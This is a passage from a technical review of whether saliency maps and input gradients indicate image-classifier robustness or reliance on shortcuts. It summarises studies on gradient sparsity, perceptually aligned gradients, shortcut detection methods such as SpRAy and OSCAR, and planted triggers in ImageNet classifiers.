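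The theorem does not cover deep networks, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. The theorem also describes what happens as ε approaches zero, whereas developers train with a fixed ε. The evidence for larger networks is therefore experimental.

Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways. One is the share of gradient entries below a threshold, which increases if all the entries shrink, even when their pattern stays the same. The other, Hoyer sparsity, depends only on the pattern. For a gradient v with d entries, it is

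(√d − ‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary length. The result is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equally large. For (3, 4, 0, 0), it is (2 − 7/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.6.

In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. It also rose with ε in deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But very few entries were exactly zero, so these gradients are sparse only in the sense that most of their values are tiny.

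### Sparsity as a measure of robustness

Sparsity avoids some of the problems with alignment. Shifting the image coordinates does not change the gradient, so it cannot change the sparsity score. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change Hoyer sparsity either. There is also a clearer theoretical reason for robust training to increase sparsity than alignment.

Sparsity does not measure the distance to the decision boundary either. In the two-pixel example without biases, the classifier with z = (1, 0) has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, and the one with z = (0.6, 0.8) has a sparsity of about 0.03. The image is 3 from the first boundary and 5 from the second, so the second classifier is harder to fool. This is also true if the limit applies to each pixel separately, because an attacker must change both pixels by about 3.6 to fool the second classifier, but only one pixel by 3 to fool the first.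 Adding a bias would change these distances without affecting sparsity.

Sparsity also depends on the type of attack used in training. When Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 against image perturbations of limited total length, robust accuracy changed but Hoyer sparsity hardly did, falling slightly as the limit increased. A network can therefore gain robustness without its gradients becoming sparser.

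Bhusal and colleagues report sparsity alongside robust accuracy for Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They use the Gini index, another measure that is 0 when all entries are equally large and approaches 1 when a few dominate.

| Dataset and training | Robust accuracy | Gini index, input gradient | Gini index, integrated gradients |
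|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Within each dataset, the more robust network has sparser maps, and the smallest gain in robustness comes with the smallest gain in sparsity. The scores are hard to interpret without an ordinary network for comparison, because a gradient score of 0.53 or 0.54 could belong to the adversarially trained ImageNette network or to the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network. They also depend on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network scores 0.77, more than the adversarially trained one scores with plain gradients. One likely reason is the black baseline, since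 these images have large black backgrounds.

Training can also raise sparsity without adversarial images. Chalasani and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 norm of a network's weights instead, which increased the Gini index by 0.022 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.081 for adversarial training. For one-layer models of two tabular datasets, the weight penalty increased the index almost as much as adversarial training did. The gradient in such models is proportional to the weights, so penalising the weights also penalises the gradient.

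Robust networks can differ for reasons unrelated to objects or edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an adversarially trained Swin Transformer had more near-zero gradient values than one trained with a gradient penalty, but almost all the difference came from the green channel. They suspected a link to the way cameras record green light but could not test it.

The size of the gradient contains useful information about robustness, but alignment and sparsity don't measure it, and heatmap software usually removes it by rescaling each map before display. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was between 2,400 and 3,900 for three ordinary ImageNet networks, but 57, 37 and 34 for adversarially trained versions, whose robust accuracies were 35.0%, 56.2% and 59.6%. For the adversarially trained networks, the norm was also much larger on images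 where an attack succeeded.

Even so, gradient size does not reliably rank classifiers by robustness. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer had a slightly larger average gradient than the one trained with a gradient penalty, yet it was more robust. Linearised robustness uses the same gradients better because it combines their size with the predicted class's lead over the other classes, but it no longer scores a saliency map. It can also be badly wrong for defences that leave a classifier with almost no gradient, because the estimated distance to the decision boundary then becomes very large.

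## Whether human-readable gradients imply robustness

Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned if people can recognise features of the depicted object or class in them. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to have such gradients, but classifiers that are not robust might have them too. Estimating robustness from a gradient's appearance therefore requires showing that readable gradients imply robustness. Even without that implication, an unreadable gradient would rule out robustness if every robust classifier had readable gradients.

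Some researchers judge readability from a single gradient map. Others change an image step by step to raise its score for another class, then check whether it begins to look like that class.

### Readable gradients without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether readable gradients are peculiar to adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image:

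f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ

A smoothed classifier averages its predictions over noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. Kaur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and altered other photographs to raise the logit of a randomly chosen class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The photographs took on features of the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas with an ordinary network they only became grainy. Higher noise levels make a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate, and tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts. The researchers judged the altered photographs by eye.

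SmoothGrad also averages the gradients at noisy copies of an image. The gradient of the smoothed network's logit is therefore the SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. A clean SmoothGrad map can't show whether a developer has deployed the smoothed network or the underlying one, which may be easy to fool without the averaging.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct training images, found that more robust classifiers generally had more recognisable structure in their gradients. This also supports inferring readability from robustness, but not the reverse.

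### Training a classifier to have readable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse inference by training classifiers to have readable gradients without showing them any adversarial images. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_y [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y))]

Here f_y is the logit for class y, and g(x, y) is a target direction for making image x look more like class y. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction and 0 when it is perpendicular. For a photograph of a cat, the added term rewards a "dog" gradient that would make the photograph look more like a dog, and likewise for every other class. λ sets the weight of this term.

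The loss needs target directions, and nobody knows the correct ones. Ganz and colleagues tried three simple choices of the form g(x, y) = r − x, which point from the current image x to a representative image r of class y. The representative was either an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all its training images, or the image most similar to x in a sample of the class.

They also derived directions from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise. Such a model estimates a score, the direction in which a noisy image would have to change to become more probable. It can do so for images in general or for images of one class, and the difference between the two is the direction that makes the class more probable:

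∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

The researchers used a medium level of noise because with very little, the two scores are almost identical and their difference means nothing to a person, and with a lot, the direction has little to do with the original image.

They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, limiting either the total length of the change (0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1) or the change to each colour value (8 on a scale of 0 to 255). The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

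| Training | ResNet-18, length limit | ResNet-18, per-value limit | Vision transformer, length limit | Vision transformer, per-value limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards class average | 47.3% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 55.4% | 24.0% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, length limit | 60.8% | 19.6% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial, per-value limit | 56.6% | 37.6% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

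The diffusion directions gave ResNet-18 nearly as much robustness as adversarial training under the length limit, but much less than the best result under the per-value limit. They also lowered its ordinary accuracy from 93.6% to 78.6%. With the vision transformer, they clearly beat adversarial training under the length limit and raised ordinary accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because adversarial training works poorly on transformers trained from scratch on so few images. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the method reached 66.0% robust accuracy under the length limit, compared with 46.3% for the better adversarially trained network.

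The benefit was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The diffusion directions gave 25.2% robust accuracy under the length limit and 5.5% under the per-value limit, compared with 2.4% and 0.0% for ordinary training.

Ganz and colleagues also report that a larger λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust. They judged readability by eye, altering images by large amounts towards a chosen class and checking whether the results had features of that class, and had no numerical measure of it. The claimed correlation is therefore between robust accuracy and a visual judgement, across networks that differed in λ and everything it affects.

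### Readability or smoothness

The experiment shows that this training makes classifiers more robust, but it doesn't show that readable gradients are the reason. Training might instead smooth the classifier, so its output changes less abruptly as the image changes. Ganz and colleagues point out that earlier methods gained robustness by penalising the size of the gradient, whereas theirs acts only on its direction. For example, multiplying all the logits by ten makes their gradients ten times larger but leaves the cosine unchanged.

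The target directions themselves favour a smooth classifier, however. Suppose the target for class y is r_y − x, where r_y is the average image of the class. The function −½‖x − r_y‖² has exactly this gradient. A classifier with these functions as its logits picks the class with the nearest average image, and the gap between any two logits is linear in the image:

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = ⟨x, r_i − r_j⟩ + constant

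This is about as smooth as a classifier can be. The added term pushes the network towards this simple solution, although the loss applies only at the training images and the classification term pulls the network away from it. A fairer test would train some networks towards readable directions and others towards equally smooth directions that people can't interpret, then compare their robustness at the same gradient size.

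Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide evidence that smoothing can produce both robustness and image-like gradients. Their gradient penalty gave a Swin Transformer both properties without using target directions or adversarial images. The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. It hardly improved the robustness of a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which have a sharp bend at zero, but it nearly matched adversarial training after the researchers replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative.

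A network trained to align its gradients with edges became more robust without an explicit penalty on gradient size. This gives a little more support to the idea that readable gradients lead to robustness, but it is not conclusive, because the training could still have made the network smoother.

*DeepDefense* (2025) trains a classifier's loss gradients to point along the input, but its theoretical argument covers only changes perpendicular to the input. If the gradient is parallel to the input, a small perpendicular change leaves the loss almost the same. A change along the gradient can still raise the loss quickly, and how quickly depends on the gradient's size, which aligning its direction does not by itself limit.

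### Robustness on and off the manifold

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers often picture them as a curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all images. Turning the head of a gazelle in a photograph moves the image along the manifold, while adding static moves it off.

Ganz and colleagues built a simple dataset of 6,000 points on a straight line in the plane, in alternating clusters of two classes. An ordinary network classified unaltered test points perfectly, but its decision boundary ran close beside the line, so an attack that moved the points slightly off the line reduced accuracy to 0%. When they trained the network so that its gradients pointed towards nearby points of the target class, which also lie on the line, accuracy under the same attack rose to 75.5%.

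Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed this idea into an explanation of readable gradients. They define relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

ρ = (average squared change in output under off-manifold noise) / (average squared change under all noise)

A low ρ means the classifier responds mostly to changes that keep the image realistic. The equivalence theorem shows that, for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the manifold of realistic images. A classifier is therefore relatively insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient lies almost along the manifold.

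Suppose the realistic images lie on a horizontal line and a classifier's gradient is (3, 1). The vertical component makes up 1/(9 + 1) = 10% of the gradient's squared length, so small vertical noise causes 10% of the average squared change in output caused by noise in both directions. A classifier with a gradient of (30, 10) has the same ratio, but the same small change to an image changes its output ten times as much. If both classifiers start with the same lead over the other class, the decision boundary is roughly ten times closer for the second. The theorem thus connects the gradient's direction with relative robustness, but an attacker cares about absolute robustness.

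Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the manifold of all realistic images from the signal manifold, which contains only the variation related to the label. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold, and hypothesise that people find gradients on this manifold readable. The signal can include shortcuts. If grass helps to predict "cow" in the data, grass is part of the signal, and a perfectly readable gradient may highlight it.

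### Why one alignment score can mean two things

Srinivas and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a numerical measure of how closely each classifier's gradient resembles a diffusion model's score for the same image. They used LPIPS, which passes two images through AlexNet and compares the network's internal activations. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of which images look alike, but nobody rated the gradients themselves in this study. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the gradient of the best possible classifier.

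They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three methods (a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and adversarial training), varying the strength of each and repeating the training with ten random seeds. To separate the two kinds of noise, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. All three methods produced the same sequence as their strength increased:

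| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Alignment with the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Strong | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falling | Falling |

At first, robust training mainly suppresses the classifier's response to unrealistic changes in the image, which reduces accuracy only slightly. Past a certain point, it also suppresses the response to realistic changes, including those that turn one class into another. The classifier then becomes less accurate and its gradients less readable.

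The same alignment score can therefore come from a weakly trained network whose output changes too easily or from an over-regularised one whose output hardly changes. Standard accuracy would often distinguish the two, but low accuracy has many other causes, and the alignment score would no longer measure robustness by itself. The problem may be rarer in practice than the curve suggests. On full-size ImageNet photographs, where Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks, alignment rose with robustness and did not decline. The decline appeared on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet, where they had deliberately over-regularised the networks.

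Their robustness measurements also used random noise instead of attacks. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so it must eventually fall if the classifier becomes inaccurate enough. In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) produced an extreme case by giving the smoothness term in training a very large weight. The resulting network labelled every image "ship". No attack could change its predictions, so it was perfectly robust in terms of distance, but its gradients were close to zero and meaningless.

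### Clearer maps without more robustness

Bhusal and colleagues made gradient maps more readable with almost no change in robustness. They inserted a small block near the start of an adversarially trained network. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. Sixty-five graduate students rated the gradient maps. They saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a gradient map from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network and a smoothed network.

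| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (Gini index), CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
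| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Between the two robust networks, students chose the smoothed one's map more than twice as often as the other's, although the smoothed network had slightly lower robust accuracy on both datasets. Some described the maps from plain adversarial training as sharp but incomplete. Students trusted the two networks almost equally, so their preference was mostly about clarity.

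Smoothing did not clearly make the maps more faithful either. On Fashion-MNIST, the ROAD score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 for plain gradients but fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. When the researchers added noise to the images, the maps changed least for the smoothed networks and most for the ordinary ones.

Relative output stability gave a different order, and adversarial training appeared to make the maps less stable. This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, and takes the worst case over small changes to the image. Adversarial training keeps the logits steadier, which shrinks the denominator, so a network can get a worse score even if its maps change no more than before. All the networks in the study were convolutional, so the results may not extend to transformers.

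### Readable gradients in classifiers that are easy to fool

A classifier can have readable gradients while being far from robust to attacks of the usual size. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained four CIFAR-10 networks against changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 per colour value. All four had gradients that visibly matched the image. When an attacker could change each value by up to 8, robust accuracy was 4.5% for the network trained with a limit of 1 and 47.4% for the one trained with a limit of 8. Against changes of up to 4, the network trained with a limit of 1 still reached 34.3%, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network. Readable gradients may therefore be evidence that a network has some robustness, but not of how much.

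Ganz and colleagues judged that all three kinds of class representative made the vision transformer's gradients more readable than those of an ordinary transformer. Yet none of these transformers exceeded 0.21% robust accuracy when the attack was limited in how much it could change each input value. They reached 14% to 15% when the limit was on the overall length of the change, so whether readable gradients go with robustness also depends on the attack.

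Helland and VanHoudnos compared images made by following the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks from random noise, and found that the more robust network did not always give the more recognisable images. Defensive distillation trains a second network on softened versions of a first network's probabilities. It does not protect against attacks, but it gave more recognisable images than ordinary training did, although a person could seldom name the class from them. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced the most robust network in the comparison but less recognisable images than two other kinds of adversarial training. These judgements rest on a few pictures per network, so they are better evidence that exceptions exist than of how common they are.

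In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) explicitly proposed that a classifier is robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret. Their defence gives a network several versions of each image at different resolutions, with random shifts and noise, and combines predictions from several of its layers. They reported that attacks on this network produced recognisable features of the target class, and that its robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

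Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid useful gradients from the attacks. With attacks adapted to the defence, they cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Most of the robustness that the readable images had seemed to confirm was an artefact of weak attacks.

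Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results also suggest that some of the readability came from the way they searched for changes to an image rather than from the classifier. They built each change by adding together patterns at several resolutions, which favours broad, natural-looking shapes. This method produced recognisable pictures even with existing classifiers that lacked their defence.

Gradients can even be made readable without changing any predictions. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, the same function h(x) can be added to every logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same on every image, including adversarial ones. If h(x) = (c/2)‖x‖², each logit's gradient gains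 the term c·x, which is a scaled copy of the image. With a large enough c, every logit's gradient looks like the image and the alignment score α is close to its maximum, but the distance to the decision boundary does not change.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because adversarial training depends on gradients. That does not protect them here, because the attacks used in training follow the gradient of the loss, and adding h does not change the loss. Researchers can therefore avoid this trick by examining the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two logits, instead of the gradient of a single logit.

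## Measuring reliance on backgrounds and shortcuts

A shortcut usually occupies a specific region of the image, such as the grass under a cow or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful saliency map should highlight that region if the classifier relies on it. Saliency maps therefore seem best suited to revealing resistance to shortcuts, rather than forms of robustness such as distance to a decision boundary, which has no location in the image.

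### Finding shortcuts by clustering saliency maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses in PASCAL VOC photographs with high accuracy. Saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the tags had long gone unnoticed.

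The researchers then tested the suspicion by changing the images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the network. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting thousands of maps this way is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. SpRAy makes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering for a person to inspect. The clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, in which a large jump between two successive values indicates well-separated groups.

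The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images fell into four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and two showed tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same shortcut produced two groups, probably because the tag's position depends on the shape of the photograph. A cue that appears in a different place in every image might not form a group.

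SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the borders of other photographs. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue borders, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding pattern. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

SpRAy can find cues like these, but it doesn't measure how much a classifier depends on them. A person must also decide whether a group represents a shortcut, and the answer isn't obvious for the hurdles. According to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a later method, Class Artifact Compensation, can reduce a trained model's reliance on such cues.

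### Comparing three classifiers with OSCAR

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan, for example, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR to test whether a classifier relies on features linked to an attribute such as sex. It compares three classifiers:

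- the test classifier, which the researchers are auditing
- a reference classifier, which learns the same task from data that balance the attribute across the labels
- an attribute classifier, which learns to predict the attribute itself

The procedure has six steps:

1. Make a saliency map of every test image for each classifier.
2. Divide all the maps into the same blocks and average the saliency within each block.
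3. Rank the blocks of each map from most to least important.
4. Take each block's median rank over all images, which gives one rank profile per classifier.
5. Correlate the profiles of the test and attribute classifiers, after removing what the reference profile explains.
6. Shuffle the blocks 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled profiles correlate as strongly as the real ones.

The result of step 5 is a partial correlation, which can be written as

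partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TR · r_AR) / √[(1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²)]

Here r_TA is the correlation between the test and attribute profiles, and r_TR and r_AR are their correlations with the reference profile. If r_TA is 0.8, r_TR is 0.6 and r_AR is 0.5, the partial correlation is about 0.72. If r_TA were 0.3 instead, it would be zero, because the two profiles' similarity to the reference would fully explain their similarity to each other.

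Achara and colleagues trained the test classifiers on data with a deliberate shortcut. In the photographs of faces, for instance, almost all blond people were women and almost everyone else was a man, with only 50 exceptions among 10,000 images. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and tried several ways of dividing the images, which gave these partial correlations:

| Images | Task | Attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
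|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | – |

To check that these numbers reflect the shortcut, the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data in steps, from under 1% to 40%. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and attribute rose, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

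A common alternative is to check whether a simple model can predict the attribute from the network's internal features. On faces, this check hardly distinguished the biased ResNet-50 from the balanced one (AUC of 0.98 against 0.97). Both networks encoded gender, but a network can encode gender without using it to decide whether someone is blond.

OSCAR can also show which blocks contribute most to the correlation, which for the faces included the lower part of the face. When Achara and colleagues reweighted locations inside ResNet-50 to suppress such regions and emphasise task-related ones, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the same weights to random locations gave an average of 21.1%. This is good evidence that the blocks mattered, because changing how the network used them improved its accuracy. On the X-rays, the gain was small for ResNet-50 (25.9%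 to 30.3%), and InceptionV3 got slightly worse.

However, the permutation test probably overstates the evidence. Grad-CAM's map for ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so neighbouring blocks have similar scores. Shuffling removes this similarity between neighbours, so two smooth but unrelated profiles can correlate more strongly than shuffled ones usually do.

A partial correlation of 0.96 does not necessarily mean more reliance on a shortcut than one of 0.80, because the calculation ignores how far the test profile is from the reference. The partial correlation can be close to 1 even when the test profile differs only slightly from the reference, as long as the difference follows the same pattern as the attribute profile.

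OSCAR also requires a label for the suspected attribute on the training images, enough data to train a balanced reference, and images in which a given block shows roughly the same thing from one image to the next. Cropped faces and chest X-rays meet the last condition, but photographs of cows taken from different distances do not.

### Planting a shortcut at increasing rates

A saliency score that measures reliance on a shortcut should rise as that reliance rises. A dose-response test checks this with an artificial cue. Researchers add the cue to an increasing share of one class's training images and train a new classifier for each share. They then measure how much each classifier depends on the cue, without using a saliency map, and check whether the saliency score rises with that dependence. They need this separate measurement because doubling the number of images with the cue may not double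 the classifier's dependence on it.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ran such a test with maps of training images. They avoided maps of test images because of an earlier experiment, in which they put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such sheep mostly highlighted the animal and could not have highlighted the square, because the photograph didn't contain one.

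Their method first looks for training images that influenced the prediction, using

S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If S is positive, a small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. If S is negative, it would increase it. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels then shows which parts of that image are responsible.

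For the dose-response test, Bacha and George used CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars. They chose 17 rates from 0% to 100%, put a coloured patch in the corner of that share of the dog images, and trained a small network from scratch at each rate. They measured dependence on the patch by adding it to test images of ships and by testing the networks on dogs without it. Networks mistook patched ships for dogs even at low patch rates, but they still recognised unpatched dogs unless almost all the dogs in training had patches. A network can therefore respond strongly to a shortcut that it doesn't need to classify images correctly.

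At each planting rate, the researchers took five patched ship images and, for each, the ten training images that most hindered a correct prediction. They measured what share of the most salient 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. This share increased with the planting rate, although they give no correlation coefficient. Part of the increase may arise because more of the training images contain a patch at higher rates, and a map can highlight a patch only in an image that has one.

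*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations, but its method scores named concepts and does not make saliency maps. To score "smiling", a program finds 50 photographs of smiling people, hides the parts that show the smile and averages the fall in the class probability. It then divides this average by the standard deviation of the individual results, so concepts with less consistent effects receive lower scores.

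In their dose-response test, Tokas and colleagues planted a block of colour, with a different colour for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured dependence on the block by the gap

accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate

This gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the block. The paper's concept score covers only genuine concepts, 26 for faces and 103 for everyday scenes, so it should fall as that reliance grows. Across the eleven classifiers for each dataset, the correlation between the gap and the average size of the concept scores was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

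These high correlations are encouraging, but any two quantities that change fairly steadily over eleven steps will correlate strongly, even if one is a poor measure of the other. The score also doesn't identify the block, since a classifier that had learned little about faces for some other reason might also respond less when the program hid a smile. The program hides part of an image and records the classifier's response, so the result is better evidence for intervening on images than for reading saliency maps.

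### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In a dose-response test, the researchers already know what the shortcut is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the shortcut. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background predict a class.

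The researchers first established which networks relied on the cue. They took images that had no cue and that the network had not assigned to the class associated with it. They then added the cue and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the associated class

They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if the score was below 0.1 for every class and cue.

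Next, they showed both kinds of network images with a tag, and compared the resulting maps with one that highlights only the tag. They measured similarity with SSIM:

| Images | Attribution method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
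| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. With gradient maps of dogs, the network that ignored the tag even scored slightly higher than the one that relied on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound classifier. The maps were even less useful for the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

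A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, guided backpropagation maps from the two kinds of network were fairly similar, with an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75. Gradient maps were less similar, at 0.32 to 0.42, but this difference may not alert the user to a fault, because gradient maps are speckled and may differ between any two networks. A user with only the faulty network also has nothing to compare its maps with.

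Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
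|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty network conclusively. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating fell from 4 to 3 for the faulty network and stayed at 4 for the normal one, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty network. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a warning did not lower the median further. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names, rejected the faulty network.

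*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the user does not know the shortcut, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective.

### Searching for planted faults

A related approach is to plant faults in a classifier and check whether people can find them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault made a particular trigger cause a particular wrong prediction. Some triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the model label any image "bullfrog". Others were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur, and the rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

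The researchers first tested saliency maps on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a pasted trigger. They applied 16 attribution methods to ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently did better than an edge detector, which is a strong baseline here because a pasted picture has many edges.

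Casper and colleagues' main test used feature synthesis, which needs no images of the trigger. A program creates or modifies an image, or a patch to paste into one, until the classifier strongly predicts a chosen class. If the classifier has learned to associate forks with cicadas, the images generated for "cicada" may look like forks. Participants saw the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. The researchers tested nine methods with 100 people each, and showed another 100 the output of all nine. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method reliably helped people identify the styles.

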